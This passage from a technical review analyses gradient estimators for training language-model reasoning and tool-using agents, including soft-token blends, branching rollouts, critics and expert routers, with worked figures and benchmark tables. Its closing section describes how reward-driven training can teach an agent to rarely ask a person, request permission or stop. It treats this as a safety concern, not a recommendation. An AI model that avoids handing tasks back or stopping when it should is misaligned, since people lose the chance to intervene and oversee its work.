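headroom = (1/α) log(average of exp(α × reward)) − average reward

This headroom measures how much reward a policy could gain by reweighting responses it can already produce. With α = 1/β, the first term is β log Z, the maximum of the KL-penalised objective. In the three-option example, the headroom for α = 1 is 2.18 − 1.5 = 0.68.

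Asadulaev and colleagues tested the prediction on 20 pretraining checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. The task was to copy a label from the prompt, and the reward was the probability of the correct answer token. The predicted gain had a rank correlation of about 0.60 with the actual gain from 10 to 30 GRPO updates. Adding the checkpoint's starting reward gave a correlation of 0.73 with the final reward. The predictor may be useful for choosing a checkpoint, but a one-token answer cannot test a claim about assigning credit over long responses. Differences in how much room the checkpoints had to improve may alone account for much of the correlation. The researchers describe their setup as partly toy-like.

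### When the blend itself is the action

SofT-GRPO uses a score function, which lets it train on blends without relaxation bias. Asadulaev and colleagues incorrectly cite it as a method that improves results by backpropagating directly through the rollout.

SofT-GRPO builds on soft thinking, in which a language model reasons with blends of tokens and then writes its final answer in ordinary tokens. The model's input at each reasoning step is the average of the token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities, which can carry information about several possible next tokens. Without noise, the reasoning is the same every time. Wu and colleagues found that this noise-free version was less accurate than sampling tokens on all three models they tried, averaged over eight benchmarks. On one model, average accuracy fell from 78.5% to 72.1%. They recommend adding Gumbel noise to restore variety.

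Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *SofT-GRPO*, turned this noisy version into a policy that GRPO can train. At each step, they add Gumbel noise ε(i) to the log-probability of every candidate token and make the Gumbel-softmax blend from the results. They treat the noisy numbers g(i) = log p(i) + ε(i) as the action. Everything that follows, including the blending, the next reasoning steps and the check of the answer, belongs to the environment. The action has an exact probability density, whose logarithm is

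sum over i of [−(g(i) − log p(i)) − exp(−(g(i) − log p(i)))]

Its derivative with respect to log p(i) is 1 − exp(−ε(i)), which averages to zero, as a score should. GRPO multiplies this score by the advantage of the whole response. No gradient passes through the reward, so a verifier is enough. The model uses the same blends after deployment, so training optimizes the reward of the policy people will use. GRADE uses blends only during training.

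This adds noise. When a blend is almost a single token, the outcome depends only on which token won, but the score still depends on the exact noise. For a token with probability 0.01 among five candidates, the ordinary score of its logit has a variance of about 0.01, while the score of the Gumbel noise has a variance of about 0.98. For any given winning token, the two scores are equal on average. ARM has the same weakness, which DisARM removes.

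Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LEPO*, use a simpler update. The model reasons in blends for the first 32 or 64 steps and then continues in ordinary tokens. For a blend z, training maximises

advantage × sum over k of z(k) log p(k)

This formula treats the blend as a label with fractional entries. It equals the usual score-function update when z is a single token, but it is an approximation for a true blend because the sum is not the log-density of z. For example, with an even choice between two options at temperature 0.5 and a reward equal to the first option's share of the blend, the exact gradient for the blended policy is 0.215. LEPO's update, with the mean reward as baseline, averages about 0.14, which has the right sign but is about a third too small. LEPO therefore avoids the mismatch between training and use, but its gradient estimate is biased.

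Both groups compared their method with GRPO on mathematics benchmarks. The table gives the average single-attempt accuracy and the share of problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts, both in percent. The groups used different training data and benchmarks, so one group's rows are not comparable with the other's.

| Method | Model | GRPO, one attempt | With blends, one attempt | GRPO, 32 attempts | With blends, 32 attempts |
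|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SofT-GRPO | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 61.3 | 61.4 | 82.4 | 85.2 |
| SofT-GRPO | Llama 3.2 3B | 32.6 | 32.8 | 55.3 | 57.1 |
| SofT-GRPO | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 73.7 | 73.7 | 88.1 | 90.2 |
| LEPO | Qwen2.5 7B | 43.5 | 45.3 | 67.6 | 69.5 |
| LEPO | Qwen2.5 3B | 34.6 | 36.1 | 62.7 | 64.4 |
| LEPO | Llama 3.2 3B | 27.7 | 29.8 | 58.2 | 60.9 |

SofT-GRPO did about as well as GRPO on a single attempt, but over 32 attempts it solved about two more problems in a hundred. GRPO tends to concentrate the policy on a few ways of answering, while the probabilities in SofT-GRPO stayed more spread out during training. SofT-GRPO took two to three times as long to train. Its responses averaged 712 tokens on the Llama model, compared with 5,254 for GRPO, but were slightly longer than GRPO's on the other two models.

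LEPO gained 1.5 to 2.1 points on a single attempt and 1.7 to 2.7 over 32 attempts. Some of that may come from tuning, because Zhou and colleagues chose the temperature and the number of blended steps by their results on MATH500, one of the six benchmarks in the averages. GRPO barely improved the Llama model over its untrained score of 27.0, so it may have been a weak baseline there.

Some blends remain unusable even without the relaxation bias. SofT-GRPO blends only the five most likely tokens, at a low temperature of 0.1. Training collapsed when Zheng and colleagues raised the temperature to 0.25 or stopped discarding the least likely tokens. They suspect the network could not interpret the resulting blends. The verifier at least gives a response made from them a low reward, so the policy learns to avoid it, whereas a relaxed reward model might score the same blends highly.

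It is also unclear whether the information in the blends causes the gains. *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) studied a chess model that reasons in hidden states instead of blended tokens. Reinforcement learning raised its share of legal moves from 48% to 61%, but replacing those states with a single fixed vector, or adding noise to them, left performance unchanged, so the improvement was mostly in the network's weights. SofT-GRPO and LEPO could be tested similarly by replacing each blend with its highest-weighted token when the model answers and checking whether accuracy drops.

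## What does this mean for agents that choose between tools?

An agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, such as web search, a code interpreter or a shell. At each step it writes reasoning and then a call, which names a tool and gives its arguments. A program outside the model executes the call and adds the output to the model's input. This repeats until the agent answers or runs out of steps, and a verifier then scores the outcome.

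The agent has few tools to choose from, but each takes substantial resources to try, and the outcome comes from outside the model. Gumbel-softmax and straight-through estimators therefore need a learned approximation of the environment. The score-function estimator works without one, but its estimates are very noisy for tools the agent seldom calls.

### A tool that the agent rarely calls

Suppose a tool has probability 0.01 and reward 1, and every other tool has reward 0. The exact gradient for the tool's logit is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. With the average reward as baseline, the estimate from one rollout is 0.98 if the agent calls the tool and 0.0001 if it does not. The estimate's standard deviation is about 0.1, ten times the gradient, so it takes about 100 rollouts to reduce the standard error to the size of the gradient. In 37% of batches of 100 rollouts, the agent never calls the tool.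 If the baseline is the batch's mean reward, the gradient estimate from those batches is zero.

A constant baseline of 0.99 would remove all the noise from this logit, but choosing it requires already knowing the rare option's reward, as with the optimal baseline in the three-option example.

A better remedy is to save the state just before the call, run every tool once from there, and multiply each tool's probability by its outcome minus the average. This is the stratified estimator for mixture weights, with tools in place of components and the rest of the task in place of the sampled point. With 20 tools it takes 20 continuations, each shorter than a full rollout. In this example the result is exact, because each tool always earns the same reward.

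The continuations are usually random too. If the rare tool succeeds half the time and the others never do, one round of 20 continuations gives an estimate of either 0.0099 or zero. The standard deviation equals the true gradient of 0.005, and the score function needs about 200 rollouts to match it. Running more continuations per tool reduces the remaining noise. Summing over the tools needs fewer rollouts here because the successful tool is rare. With two equally likely tools, summing over both did no better than averaging two ordinary rollouts.

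Removing the noise does not make the gradient larger. With two tools and steps of size 1, exact gradient ascent still needs about 55 steps to raise the better tool's probability from 0.01 to 0.5.

### One tool, many strings

The policy assigns probabilities to tokens, so a tool's probability is the total probability of all the strings that call it. A search tool, for example, is called with a different string for each query. Running every tool once therefore means fixing each tool's name and sampling its arguments from the model, which adds another source of randomness.

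The agent's reasoning may also have settled the choice before it makes the call. Kang, Diao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* with a model that reads images and can use Python, web search and a zoom tool. They fixed the reasoning up to the first call, sampled 16 continuations, and had a language model group the calls by intent. The 16 calls fell into about three groups on average, but for around 30% of the fixed passages, they all fell into one group.

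Many methods try alternatives at the steps where the policy's entropy is highest. *APPO* (2026) warns that high entropy may reflect uncertainty about wording rather than about which action to take. Four equally likely phrasings of the same query have an entropy of 1.39 nats, while an even choice between searching and asking the user has 0.69. A program that ranks steps by token entropy would use its extra rollouts on the phrasings.

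### What a shared reward does to tool use

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, whether or not the tool call affected the outcome. When Kang and colleagues trained with it, between 20% and 35% of rollouts used a tool, and the share did not grow during training. On about 40% of the questions where the model tried a tool, every rollout that used one was wrong. For rollouts without tools, the figure was about 25%. Part of that gap arises because the tool-using group was usually smaller, and a smaller group is more likely to fail completely at the same success rate.

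AXPO applies when all the tool-using rollouts for a question fail. It keeps the reasoning before a failed call, samples new calls from that point, and computes advantages among the new continuations. Tool use rose by 28 points during training. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 62.3% accuracy on nine benchmarks with AXPO, compared with 60.5% with GRPO. Most of the gain came on tasks that require looking closely at an image, where tools matter most.

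AXPO's reward rule causes some of the rise in tool use. It gives the reasoning before a tool call a reward of 1 if any of the new continuations succeeds. With four continuations that each succeed 20% of the time, that happens in 59% of cases, so the gradient favours calling tools even when the average call does not help.

Simpler remedies did less well than AXPO. In a comparison on four benchmarks, GRPO scored 51.9%, GRPO with twice as many rollouts scored 52.4%, and AXPO scored 53.9%. Adding a bonus for tool calls lowered the score to 50.8%, and adding a penalty lowered it to 46.0%.

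### Branching from a saved state

*Branching Policy Optimization* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that a program can often save and restore an agent's environment. It first runs one complete rollout. It then restores the environment at the steps with the highest entropy, samples other actions from the policy and runs each to the end. The leave-one-out baseline uses only rollouts that started from the same state.

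This removes the noise from everything before the branch. Suppose the agent succeeds 90% of the time from half of the states it reaches and 10% of the time from the other half. The 0/1 reward has a variance of 0.25, of which 0.16 comes from the state the agent reached and 0.09 from what happened afterwards. With four returns, the leave-one-out advantage has a variance of 0.33 for independent rollouts and 0.12 for rollouts that share the state. In the experiments, the variance of the gradient's length was 42% to 58% of GRPO's.

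Giving earlier steps a discounted copy of the advantages from later branch points is harder to justify. Those advantages average zero over the actions at the branch, however good the earlier step was, so the copies add noise but no credit on average. Yet removing the copies lowered success by 1.8 to 2.4 points, which the theory does not explain.

In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied branching to agents that fix software bugs. They restored up to four states per rollout, sampled a different call at each, and let the policy finish the task. The original call's advantage is the reward of the original rollout minus the reward of the alternative.

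Because the alternative must differ from the original call, the baseline depends on the sampled option, which biases the gradient. With probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and outcomes (1, 2, 4), this rule gives an average gradient of (−0.63, 0.28, 0.35) instead of (−0.35, 0.10, 0.25), so the signs are right but the proportions are wrong. The estimate also contains noise from two random continuations, so its variance is lower than GRPO's only if the continuations' rewards are strongly correlated.

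| Study | Benchmark | GRPO (%) | Branching (%) | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, 7B model | WebShop (simulated online shop) | 62.1 | 67.8 | Similar number of returns |
| He and colleagues, 7B model | ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 60.5 | 66.4 | Similar number of returns |
| He and colleagues, 7B model | SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | 24.0 | 29.8 | Similar number of returns |
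| Li and colleagues, 14B model | SWE-bench Verified | 36.7 | 41.7 | Equal training time |
| Kang and colleagues, 8B model | Nine benchmarks with images | 60.5 | 62.3 | 25% more rollouts for branching |

He and colleagues also ran their method on WebShop without branching, at the same budget. It reached 62.4%, so branching accounts for most of the gain there. Li and colleagues compared two uses of the same branches, each with 48 GPU-hours. Replacing a failed rollout with a successful branch gave 34.4%, while using the difference in reward as the advantage gave 36.2%. GRPO reached 33.3%. When they doubled the overhead of saving, restoring and replaying states, the lead over GRPO shrank, and at four times the overhead it was gone.

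Other methods change what they compare. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) tries three decisions from one restored state, continues each by always picking the most likely token, and uses the results as preference data. This removes the randomness of the continuations but measures how each decision works out for an agent that never samples, which may differ from the policy being trained. *TACO* (2026) needs no extra rollouts. It has the model answer before and after a tool call, and values the call as the second outcome minus the first. That works only if the model can sensibly answer without the tool. *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (2025) branches after the tool has returned its result, so it compares ways of using the result instead of different calls. In Kang and colleagues' comparison it scored 51.3%, slightly below GRPO.

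### Branching can still miss the rare tool

He and colleagues sample the alternatives from the policy itself. If a tool has probability 0.01, the chance that it appears among four samples is about 4%. The rules for choosing where to branch make unlikely tools even less likely to be tried. A 99-to-1 choice has an entropy of 0.056, but Li and colleagues branch only where the average entropy of a call's tokens exceeds 0.4. A choice between two tokens reaches that level only if the less likely one has a probability of at least about 14%.

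Reinforcement learning can fail to teach a policy to use an option that it almost never samples. In *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics with a prompt that told it to use code. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model made no code calls inside its reasoning. The prompt affected only the final answer, so the rollouts contained almost no such calls to reward.

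DART inserts code calls by adding a short hint at an uncertain point in the reasoning. The hint ends by opening a code block, so the model has to write code there. Before training, 36% of the problems had at least one correct rollout with inserted code and no correct rollout without code. The trained model made 10.7 code calls per problem on a mathematics contest without any hints, compared with 6.8 when training used the same branches but gave every token in a rollout the same advantage. This suggests that most of the change came from trying the tool and the rest from assigning credit more precisely.

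DART's gradient is biased because its loss omits a weight. When a program forces a tool call, an unbiased estimator multiplies the update by the policy's probability of making that call, divided by the program's probability of forcing it. If the program always forces a call to the tool with probability 0.01, the weight is 0.01, so omitting it makes the update up to 100 times larger than the exact gradient. This bias helps the model learn to use a useful tool quickly, but it would also amplify a lucky result.

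The effect on accuracy was smaller than the effect on tool use. DART scored 73.5% on the 30-problem contest, against 71.3% for the model that never called code while reasoning, a gap of less than one problem. An earlier method that gives a bonus for using code early also produced about ten calls per problem and scored 70.6%, but many of its calls did nothing useful. With an 8-billion-parameter model, that method beat DART on the following year's contest, 61.1% to 57.6%.

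### A critic that scores every tool

A learned critic can replace the extra continuations. It takes the state and predicts an outcome Q(k) for each tool, and the exact formula gives the gradient with Q in place of f. One pass through the critic covers all the tools, so the choice of tool adds no noise to the gradient.

The critic learns from the agent's own rollouts, however, so it sees the rare tool about once in 100 calls. If it predicts 0 for that tool, the gradient estimate is zero every time, which is precise and wrong. To remove the bias, training can add a score-function term for the critic's error:

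estimate = gradient of [p(1) Q(1) + … + p(K) Q(K)] + [f(D) − Q(D)] × score of D

Here D is the sampled tool. If the critic predicts 0.8 for the rare tool and 0 for the rest, the first part gives 0.0079 and the second adds the missing 0.0020 on average. The standard deviation falls from 0.1 to 0.02. If the critic predicts 0 for every tool, the estimate is the same as the plain score function estimate, so the noise doesn't fall. A critic therefore reduces the noise only after the agent has tried the tool often enough for the critic to learn its value.

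### A blended choice as input to the critic

Some critics take the action as an input instead of returning one score per action. MADDPG, which Lowe and colleagues introduced in 2017 for groups of agents that learn together, trains a critic for each agent that sees every agent's observations and actions. Ahilan and Dayan (2020), in *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication*, give its gradient as

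average of [slope of the agent's action with respect to its parameters] × [slope of Q with respect to that action]

This method takes a pathwise gradient through the critic instead of the environment. The gradient with respect to a discrete action is undefined, so the usual approach is to give the critic a Gumbel-softmax blend of the actions. The environment never has to accept a blend, so the method can be used where direct relaxation can't.

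Relaxed inputs are still a problem for the critic, because it learns only from actions that agents took, not from blends of them. With one agent and 20 tools, the blend is unnecessary because the critic can score each tool separately. It becomes useful when several agents act at once, since four agents with 20 options each have 160,000 joint actions.

Outdated data can also mislead the critic. Ahilan and Dayan studied a speaker that sends messages to guide a listener to one of five landmarks. MADDPG trains on stored experience, where old messages no longer match what the speaker would send now, and it typically learned to reach only four landmarks reliably. When the researchers replaced the old messages with messages from the speaker's current policy, the agents reached all five more often. An agent whose tools are other learning agents would have the same problem.

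### When the tools are parts of the network

If the options are neural modules inside the model, the outcome can be differentiable end to end. *Neural Bayesian Sequential Routing* (Huang, 2026) uses straight-through Gumbel-softmax to pick a path through a graph of small expert networks. Straight-through gives each expert a slope, which is the loss gradient at the point where the experts' outputs join, multiplied by that expert's output. Training therefore has to run every expert to get all the slopes, even though only one expert is needed for the answer. This takes little compute when the modules are small, but it is impossible when an option is a web search.

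*Phase-Aware Mixture of Experts for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines the two situations. Its agent has four experts, each a small set of trained weights added to a frozen language model. At every step a router picks one expert, which writes the next action. The reward comes from the environment, so the router learns by REINFORCE. Training also penalizes each switch of experts between consecutive steps. The count of switches has no slope, so the backward pass replaces it with a smooth measure of disagreement between the router's probabilities at the two steps.

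On ALFWorld, the agent solved 93.8% of tasks with this straight-through penalty and 93.6% when Yang and colleagues used Gumbel-softmax for the penalty instead. The difference is negligible, since one of the 140 test tasks is worth 0.7 points. Elsewhere, the paper reports the spread of the 93.8% figure as 2.4 points in one table and 0.8 in another.

The comparison shows that either estimator is good enough for the penalty. It does not show which estimator is better for choosing an expert, because both versions used REINFORCE for that. It also does not test a choice whose outcome comes from outside the router, since the penalty is a known function of the router's own outputs. The penalty itself matters a great deal, since success fell to 85.2% without it.

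The router's use of REINFORCE is also unusual, because it always picks the most probable expert, while the score-function identity requires sampling. With probabilities (0.6, 0.4), this router always picks the first expert, and no rollout from that state shows how the second would have done. Yang and colleagues start with a high temperature to encourage exploration, but dividing all the logits by the same number does not change which is largest. A rule that switched experts every five steps reached 92.2%, so at most a small part of the agent's success depends on how well the router learns.

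### Asking a person, or stopping

Rare use is a safety problem for some options an agent may have, such as asking a person for help, requesting permission or stopping. The experiments above involve ordinary tools, so applying their results to these options is an inference, but the arithmetic is the same.

Suppose that in some situation an agent succeeds 10% of the time if it carries on, for a reward of 1, while handing the task back earns 0.3 and is therefore the better choice. If the agent hands back 1% of the time, the exact gradient for that logit is 0.002, and it takes about 100 rollouts from that situation for the signal to match the noise. If it hands back 0.1% of the time, fewer than 1% of groups of eight rollouts include that choice. The probability of handing back then stays roughly where it was before training, or changes as a side effect of updates to other actions through shared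 parameters. Neither outcome can be detected from a rising average reward, because the situations that call for handing back may be a small share of the tasks.

A more accurate estimator helps only if the option can earn a reward. If a verifier gives 1 for a solved task and 0 for everything else, stopping always earns 0. The exact gradient for stopping is its probability times (0 − average reward), which is never positive. Trying stopping more often would then make the agent learn more quickly not to stop.

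Stopping takes the least compute to test by branching, because it ends the rollout. Asking a person a question is harder to test, because the outcome depends on the reply, and a training run cannot put the same question to a person thousands of times. A simulated user makes the branch repeatable, but the agent then learns when the simulated user's answers are useful, which may differ from when a real person's are.
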